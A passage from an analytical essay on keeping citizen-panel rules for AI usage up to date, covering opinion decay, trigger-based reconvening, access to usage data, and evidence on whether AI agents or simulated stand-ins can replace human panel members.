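These figures probably overstate how long opinions last, because the follow-up reports only policy changes that were still significant after three months. The delay was also much shorter, three months rather than ten, and the 2019 participants had gone home to an unusually bitter presidential campaign. The two polls don't show how much of the difference came from the subject, the delay or the campaign.

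Other evidence is also mixed. Siu followed more than 400 first-time voters who deliberated in July 2024 and found that some of their opinion changes persisted in surveys before and after that year's election. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* reports that participants in a deliberation on the single currency still had their new knowledge three months later. People may therefore drift back to their old opinions for reasons other than forgetting the facts, such as their friends' views.

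Fishkin and colleagues argue that this drift does not undermine a public consultation, because the purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. In their view, a later opinion formed from one-sided news is no better guide. This argument is persuasive for a decision that a government makes once, but less so for a usage rule that people live under for years, because even former panel members may no longer agree with it. The developer can reduce this problem by publishing the panel's reasons alongside the rule.

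These findings also mean that a developer cannot check an old result just by calling the same people a year later. If support has fallen from 60% to 50%, participants may have learned something from using the product, or the effect of the deliberation may have worn off. Having a new group deliberate with an updated briefing would be a better check.

### Comparing five remedies

The main remedies differ in how much of members' time they take and in what they miss. The table shows how many member-weekends (one person attending for one weekend) each would need over the next four years, assuming an original panel of 400 members. The designs are invented.

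| Remedy | Design | Member-weekends | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule lapses after two years unless a new panel of 400 renews it | 800 | A company that dislikes the rule can wait for it to lapse |
| Fixed-interval repeat | A new panel of 400 meets every year | 1,600 | The company pays for panels when nothing has changed |
| Trigger | A new panel of 400 meets when usage or abilities change by a set amount | 400 each time | The trigger may measure the wrong thing |
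| Rotating standing panel | 100 people meet twice a year, and 25 leave each time | 800 | Members may stop resembling the public |
| Top-up sample | 200 new users deliberate every two years | 400 | Existing users and non-users may have changed too |

An expiry date forces a review of the rule, though not necessarily a careful one. The US Congress set expiry dates for parts of the 2001 Patriot Act, then repeatedly extended those provisions before letting them lapse in 2020. For a panel's rule, the greater danger is that the developer fails to convene a new panel and regains full control when the rule expires. The mandate should therefore keep the old rule in force until a new panel replaces it.

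Repeating a panel at fixed intervals is easy to understand, and it is hard for a company to skip one unnoticed. The repeats also record how opinion changes, provided that the questions stay the same. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists a Meta forum for every year from 2022 to 2025, but their subjects ranged from virtual worlds to AI glasses, so nobody can use the series to trace opinion on chatbot romance. An annual panel could also meet a month before an important product comes out, and would then be unable to consider it until eleven months after its release.

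A standing panel, similar to East Belgium's permanent citizens' council, can react faster because its members already know the subject. But a year after their single weekend together, participants in America in One Room still had unusual voting intentions. Members who meet twice a year would probably become even less typical. Replacing a quarter of them at each meeting limits their service to two years, and comparing new members' opinions with those of longer-serving ones would show how far the panel had drifted.

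A top-up sample is the cheapest remedy if the main change is that new people have arrived. In the reweighting example, the question was whether more than 38% of new users supported the rule. If 30% of a sample of 100 did, the margin of error would be 9 points, so the true figure could still be above 38%. With 200 people the margin would fall to about 6 points, which would rule that out. The new users also need to deliberate, because otherwise the developer would be combining their first answers with the original panel's considered ones. Simulated re-polling with AI stand-ins would be cheaper still, but the developer would first need evidence that the stand-ins answer as people would.

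### A trigger rule for a panel's result

A trigger seems the best basis for most usage rules, with a new panel after four years if nothing sets it off sooner. It needs a separate test for each way in which a result can age:

| Change | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Users | An age, sex or language group's share of users has changed by 10 percentage points since the panel met | A top-up sample from the groups that grew |
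| Uses | A use covered by the rule has at least doubled its share and now makes up 5% or more of all use | A new panel |
| Opinions | Support in a yearly public survey has moved by 10 points since the first such survey | A new panel |
| Abilities | The model can do something that the rule covers and the panel's briefing did not describe | A new panel |

An independent committee would apply the tests every quarter. Once a test was met, the developer would have six months to hold the top-up or new panel, and the existing rule would stay in force meanwhile. The yearly survey should use a fresh random sample and the same wording each time. It would record people's answers without deliberation, so it could show that opinion had moved but not what people would think after deliberating.

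The committee should compare each quarter with the same quarter in an earlier year, because use varies with the calendar. Personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork apps rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. With a trigger based on a single week, the committee could easily mistake a school break for a lasting change.

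Ten points is a fairly high threshold for a change in users. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages from users with typically feminine names rose by 9.6 points, and the share from 18- to 24-year-olds fell by 8.7. Neither change would have reached the threshold, even if shares of users had moved as much as shares of messages. A threshold this high is probably right for most rules, because if a group whose support differs by 20 points from everyone else's grows by ten points as a share of users, total support moves by only two points. For a result within a few points of 50%, the committee should set a lower threshold before the panel disbands.

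### Testing the rule on the shift from chatbots to agents

The shift to agents is a useful test because it changed what many usage rules needed to cover. Suppose that a panel had written rules for chatbots in October 2023, the month of Meta's forum. The trigger would have worked roughly as follows:

| Date | What happened | Would a test be met? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI let people build custom versions of ChatGPT that could use outside services. | Abilities: arguably |
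| October 2024 | Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer. | Abilities: yes, for Anthropic |
| January 2025 | OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use websites. | Abilities: yes, for OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Anthropic published figures on automation by its business customers. | Uses: probably, if an earlier figure existed |

The test of abilities would have triggered a new panel first. If the committee had acted on Operator in January 2025, OpenAI would have had to hold the panel by July, when it released a more capable ChatGPT agent to many more subscribers. The panel's advice could have arrived just in time for that release.

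But the same test could have required a new panel in November 2023, only a few weeks after the first one. Custom versions of ChatGPT could do little unsupervised, so a committee might reasonably have waited. If it read the test too loosely, nearly every product launch would require a panel. To reduce this problem, the original briefing should list its assumptions about what the chatbot can and cannot do, such as "the chatbot cannot make a purchase or send a message by itself". The committee can then check whether each assumption holds for the new product.

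The tests of users and uses would have helped much less. OpenAI's monthly series starts in July 2024, and the company published its first detailed study of ChatGPT use only in September 2025, so outsiders had no baseline from October 2023.

The figures can also mislead because they leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that technical work is probably moving to such agents. Someone who saw only that programming, maths and data analysis had fallen from 13.5% to 4.6% of ChatGPT messages might conclude that people were losing interest in using AI for code.

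In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of uses by businesses that had connected their own software to Claude involved automation, in which people hand over a task instead of working through it with the model. The figure was about 50% in Claude's ordinary chat app. A trigger that covered only the app would similarly have missed the customers who were delegating the most.

The choice of measure also matters, because a trigger can miss large changes in how people work. Anthropic now rates how much people leave to Claude's judgement in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, average only 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat and Cowork apps. Yet someone writing a blog post in the apps typically goes through 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session for the same job has a single human instruction. Everyone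 could have moved from the apps to Claude Code without setting off a trigger that required a half-point change.

An annual schedule would have done about as well in this case. Meta and Stanford held their forum on agents in October 2024, a year after the one on chatbots, though no trigger required it. The advantage of a trigger is that it also obliges reluctant companies to consult the public.

### Who holds the usage data

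A developer that controls the data behind a trigger can delay that trigger by choosing what to measure, and may do so without intending to deceive. OpenAI's public figures exclude business accounts, people who have deleted their accounts and people who opted out of having their conversations used for training. Those who left or opted out might have the strongest opinions on privacy rules.

Revisions to the data can also mislead a committee. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that the latest release shows a smaller rise in information-seeking than earlier data did. Gizmodo, citing OpenAI's 2025 study, reported that work-related use fell from about 47% of interactions in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025. In the new series, it fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. A committee that joined the two series would see a rise after June 2025 that may never have happened. When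 a company changes its method, it should publish results from both the old and new methods for several overlapping months.

OpenAI already lets outsiders check some of its work. It publishes its classifier's instructions, so researchers can try them on public conversations and see whether the labels make sense. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) adds downloadable figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. These could help advisers to a panel on, for example, the use of AI in hiring, but OpenAI chose which figures to release.

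*Grounding AI Policy* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2024) discusses three ways to share more usage data: users can donate their own records, companies can publish transparency reports, and companies can give researchers data directly. A panel could try the first at little cost by inviting its members to donate their chat histories. The members who agreed might not be typical, but the panel could still roughly compare their records with the company's figures.

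In spring 2026, Anthropic tried direct sharing by letting groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR design their own studies, each using roughly 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic (2026), the contracts allowed it to review the findings only for accuracy, users' privacy, confidential information and details that could help people break its rules. The groups could publish results that embarrassed the company. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections.

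The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. This protects users' privacy but makes badly worded questions hard to detect. The groups practised on a public collection of chats with more casual and creative use than Claude's real traffic, and some questions that worked on those chats later produced misleading categories on the real traffic.

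Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described how users got around its safeguards. The changes affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and the company told the researchers what it had changed and why. The restriction is sensible, but those few categories could matter to a panel reviewing a rule on misuse. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine them and tell the panel whether the changes affected the test.

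The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, so it would be hard to repeat for every rule each quarter. It would be more practical for the committee to fix two or three measures when the original panel meets, have an auditor check them once a year, and pay for an independent survey of who uses the model. The survey would also count people instead of messages.

### The developer's case for stable rules

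Developers have good reasons to resist constant revision. A company that builds a tenant-screening service on Claude needs to know that the rules will not change a month after launch. Ordinary users also need time to learn the rules. After each change, staff have to update filters, retrain models and decide old appeals under new wording. If rules changed every quarter, enforcement would probably become less consistent.

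Frequent panels could also weaken the public's influence. A developer that disliked a result could keep convening panels until one agreed with it, so it should not be able to call an early panel by itself. The committee should decide whether a test has been met.

Developers already change their own rules often. Anthropic has rewritten its restrictions on political campaigning twice since June 2024, and OpenAI updated its Model Spec four times between September 2025 and August 2026. A panel's rule that lasted two years would be more stable than many of the rules customers follow now. It could also come with three months' notice, compared with the roughly five weeks Anthropic gave for its November 2026 policy.

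A mandate can also make rules more stable by keeping each one in force for at least a year, except in emergencies or when the AI gains important new abilities. It can also prevent changes based on chance differences between panels. If 53% of one 400-person panel support a rule and 48% of the next do, sampling error alone could explain the difference. The developer could keep the rule for now and change it only if a third panel also opposed it. That would favour whichever rule came first, so the mandate should require the third panel within a year.

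## Using AI stand-ins for panel members

Convening a new panel each time a product changes would take a developer several months and cost money. AI stand-ins, which are AI agents that deliberate in place of people, could be much cheaper. A developer could rerun them overnight and have them consider all of its prohibited uses instead of a handful. It could also show them information it would not give to several hundred members of the public, such as test results for an unreleased model.

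Some stand-ins are agents that interview a particular person and speak for her in the discussion. She can read what the agent wrote and object. Other stand-ins only simulate people. If a developer tells a model to answer as a 62-year-old farmer in Iowa, there is no real farmer to correct the answer. Developers can also simulate real people from their survey records, but as Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *HABERMOLT*, those people cannot see or correct what the model does. The difference between representing and simulating a person shrinks if the interview is short, because the model then has to guess whatever the person did not say.

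### The Google DeepMind experiments

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tested agents that represent people. An agent interviews each person about the topic. The agents then discuss it by text under aliases, each sending one message per round. After every round, another model, the Policy Writer, revises a draft policy in light of their messages.

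The researchers first ran 1,000 deliberations in which simulated people set rules for "swarms" of AI agents. The simulated people agreed suspiciously fast, and every deliberation ended at the earliest round allowed. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kind of action. To create real conflict, the researchers then had the simulated people divide a budget of 100% among four priorities. On privacy, for example, a larger share for limiting government surveillance left less for making companies ask permission to use personal data.

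They then recruited 746 Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person went through three processes in random order:

| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Wrote messages in a discussion with four AI agents that played other people | 7.6 |
| Representation by an agent | Gave an interview, after which an agent joined the discussion for them | 6.9 |
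| Single AI | Gave an interview to one model, which wrote the budget without any discussion | 6.1 |

People preferred taking part themselves, but being represented came fairly close. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. The agents closed only a little over half of the gap in the final side-by-side ratings in the table, and about 40% in the ratings that people gave during each process.

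"Direct" participation in this study meant talking with AI agents. No participant talked with another human, so the study cannot show how far agents fall short of a real panel. Participants split evenly when asked to compare being represented with joining a discussion among humans, but none had tried such a discussion in the study. Some also found it hard to keep up with the AI agents, which may have made direct discussion less attractive than it would be among people.

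Participants' satisfaction is also a limited test of the agents. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but the study did not check whether the same people would have reached similar budgets together.

### Why some agents had more influence

Before involving real people, the researchers ran 5,947 budget deliberations with simulated ones to see what gave an agent influence. They measured how similar the group's final budget was to what each simulated person had wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the four differences add up to 40 points. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80 out of 100.

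Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their person's preferred percentages. Agents that spoke later in the round also had more influence. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least.

A repeat of the experiment using only Google's Gemini models gives a sense of the sizes. The first two rows extend the published effects across the full range of each instruction:

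| Change to one agent | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Writes about 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Has the lowest cooperativeness setting instead of the highest | 3.1 points |
| States its person's preferred percentages | 2.5 points |
| Speaks last instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Uses the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |

These gains are substantial compared with the benefit of having an agent at all. A group's budget was 6.2 points closer to the wishes of someone whose agent took part than to those of someone whose agent did not. If the first four effects can be added together, an agent with all four advantages would gain 10.7 points over an agent with none.

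This undermines the equality that a lottery is supposed to provide. Even if organisers balance a panel by age and education, a member who knows how to instruct an AI can have more influence than one who does not. Members would also have a reason to make their agents less cooperative. Participants with less cooperative agents were keener on being represented, and one complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". If everybody asked for long, uncompromising messages, nobody would gain an advantage and the discussion would get worse. About 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

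Organisers could give every agent the same model, instructions and word limit, and change the speaking order each round. Anthis and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a fixed number of speaking turns. A simpler protection is to let people vote individually at the end, as in a Deliberative Poll. A wordy agent might still persuade others, but it could not move the final text towards the wishes of the person it represents merely by writing more.

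### Habermolt: agents that act while their users are away

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate in their users' place. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At regular intervals, it looks for open deliberations, joins those it judges it has enough information about, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. It also ranks statements that agents have proposed, and the site picks a winner using the Habermas Machine's voting method. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

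Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they first interviewed the user on the topic. On a common measure of text similarity, where 1 is the maximum, opinions written from notes averaged 0.745 and those written after topic interviews averaged 0.649. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. But in one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The models were probably giving, in part, their own usual answer to the question.

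Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email invited them to check a questionable action. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site itself, only eight revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been happy with what their agents wrote, but many probably hadn't looked. Corrections did not change what an agent had already written in similar deliberations.

The winning statements would also be of limited use to someone drafting a usage policy. Two AI judges rated how actionable they were, with average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, where 2 means a statement gives a direction without specifics. Low and colleagues found that statements acceptable to all the agents tended to be generic, which is also a problem for human assemblies with high voting thresholds.

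### How well models predict people's answers

The most encouraging evidence comes from agents built on long interviews. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to 150 questions from a long-running national survey:

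| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everybody | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People contradict themselves often enough that 72.8% is a good result. But stand-ins built from demographic details were hardly more accurate than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer, so a developer that wants useful stand-ins has to interview people first. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the initial surveys and experiments. At that rate, paying 400 people would cost $24,000. The developer saves money only if it uses the same interviews for many clauses.

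Stand-ins seem to do worse on unfamiliar questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and then tested it on 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. Its predictions were no more accurate than those from demographics alone. The correlation between people's answers and their stand-ins' answers averaged only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) cites later work with similar results, in which richer data mostly helped models reproduce the average answer. Clauses on AI companions or agents may be closer to these new subjects than to the familiar survey questions Park's team used.

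Stand-ins can be unreliable even for a developer that needs only the panel's overall percentages. Their individual errors often do not cancel out, because all the stand-ins share a model and tend to err in the same direction. Peng and colleagues calculate that their stand-ins estimated average answers about as well as a random sample of ten people would. A sample of that size has a margin of error of 31 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and creating more stand-ins would not reduce it.

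Simulated groups also misrepresent how people disagree. Even when given interviews and survey answers, the simulations in Park's study varied less than the real people, and their attitudes were more closely tied to political ideology. A panel of them would therefore look more partisan than the public.

The errors can be larger outside the United States. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared 640 simulated Koreans with national surveys on eight policy questions and found an average gap of about 30 percentage points. On one question about help for working parents, every simulated person preferred flexible hours to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. The simulation matched the surveys on which of two demographic groups was more favourable in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

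A test on questions about AI would be more useful to developers. CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* proposes one based on the organization's Global Dialogues surveys. A model receives a group's answers to some questions and predicts how the group's answers will split on another, such as whether emotional bonds with chatbots are acceptable. The paper reports no results. Even a good score would not show that a model can predict how deliberation changes opinions, because the test does not compare a group's answers before and after discussion.

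### Whether stand-ins change their minds as people do

To replace a panel, stand-ins would have to start with the right opinions and then change them in the right direction. Jang's team tested this against a real Deliberative Poll from 2017 on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. They used survey records of 498 real respondents to create agents, gave the agents summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. They repeated this with six models:

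| Share in favour of resuming construction | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Simulated panels, lowest to highest | 29% to 89% | 34% to 63% | 31% to 49% |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping.

Most of the opinion change in the simulated debates did not depend on what other agents wrote, even though the debates looked convincing, with agents answering one another's points and changing sides. When the researchers hid the agents' messages from each other, the final results differed by at most nine percentage points. In real Deliberative Polls, by contrast, Goyal and colleagues found that the support people heard for a proposal strongly predicted how their opinions changed, especially when speakers justified their support well.

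Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, ran a similar test using the 2019 America in One Room poll. Their simulated participants read balanced briefings and then answered questions about supporters of the other party. Among the real participants, hostility had fallen by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In simulations using GPT-5.1, it rose by 0.50 points. With three other models it fell, but by five to seven times as much as among the real participants, and with a fifth it hardly changed.

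That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the real participants also spent a weekend talking to each other. The simulations' response to unrelated articles is harder to excuse. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, simulations using GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash became less hostile by 0.75 points, apparently a larger change than deliberation produced in the real participants.

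Neither test used agents built from long interviews, and Wali and Tayyab's models are now fairly old, so interview-based agents or newer models might do better. But a developer has no good reason to assume that stand-ins can reproduce a real panel's final answers until somebody demonstrates it.

### Amplifier, stopgap or no substitute

Anthis's team recommends using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. A developer could interview several hundred people about its whole usage policy, have agents modelled on them discuss every clause, and send the most divisive clauses to a human panel. Agents could also look for missing options. In the campaigning example, they might suggest allowing targeting if campaigns publish every message. Jang and colleagues likewise think simulated debates could bring out arguments for people to consider, though they had no way to measure whether the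 agents covered real people's views. Mistakes at this stage would do limited harm if organisers also take suggestions from elsewhere and people make the final decision.

Using stand-ins as a stopgap between panels is riskier. A stand-in reflects what a person thought when interviewed. If she has since spent a year using AI agents and changed her mind about them, her stand-in will still give her old opinion. Such changes are a main reason to hold another panel. Stand-ins are more plausible for a new clause that closely resembles one the panel has already considered.

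A developer could test that use in advance. If a panel votes on 40 proposals, the organisers could give the stand-ins the members' interviews and their final answers on 30 proposals, then check whether the stand-ins predict the answers on the other ten to within the panel's margin of error. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, so an outside body would have to run the test. The paper also warns that an imperfect simulation can become the accepted baseline for later decisions once it enters the official record. Any rule that relies on stand-ins should therefore lapse when the next human panel meets.

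Critics of replacing panel members with AI argue that deliberation is valuable because people reconsider their views and justify them to each other. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that this requires human engagement, and that agreement reached without it lacks the learning that makes people treat the result as binding. On this view, if a stand-in sticks to what its person said in the interview, the deliberation is just an opinion poll, and if it changes its position, the new opinion is the model's until the person accepts it.

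People may reconsider their positions somewhat even when an agent speaks for them. In the DeepMind study, participants changed their budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent represented them, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion. However, people rarely divide a budget the same way twice, and the study had no group that simply answered again, so it is unclear how much of the change came from reconsidering. Low and colleagues consider it an open question whether delegated deliberation can change the people it represents.

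Organisers could pay people to read their agent's discussion and then vote themselves. This would answer much of the objection but give up some of the savings. Habermolt suggests that few people would do it unprompted. Another cheap option, which still measures real people's opinions, is to have them talk to a model one at a time. Hewitt and colleagues found that such conversations moved opinions in the same direction as Deliberative Polls. When a result will bind a developer or support a claim about what the public wants, the critics have the better case, and people should deliberate and vote themselves.

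Access to confidential information is the hardest benefit of AI stand-ins to get in any other way, but an agent cannot explain a decision based on that information without revealing it. If an agent reads secret test results and then supports a stricter filter than the panel member it represents wanted, she has to trust an agent that the company probably runs. For most clauses, it would be better for a human panel to work from independent testers' error rates, as in the earlier example of the cybersecurity filter.
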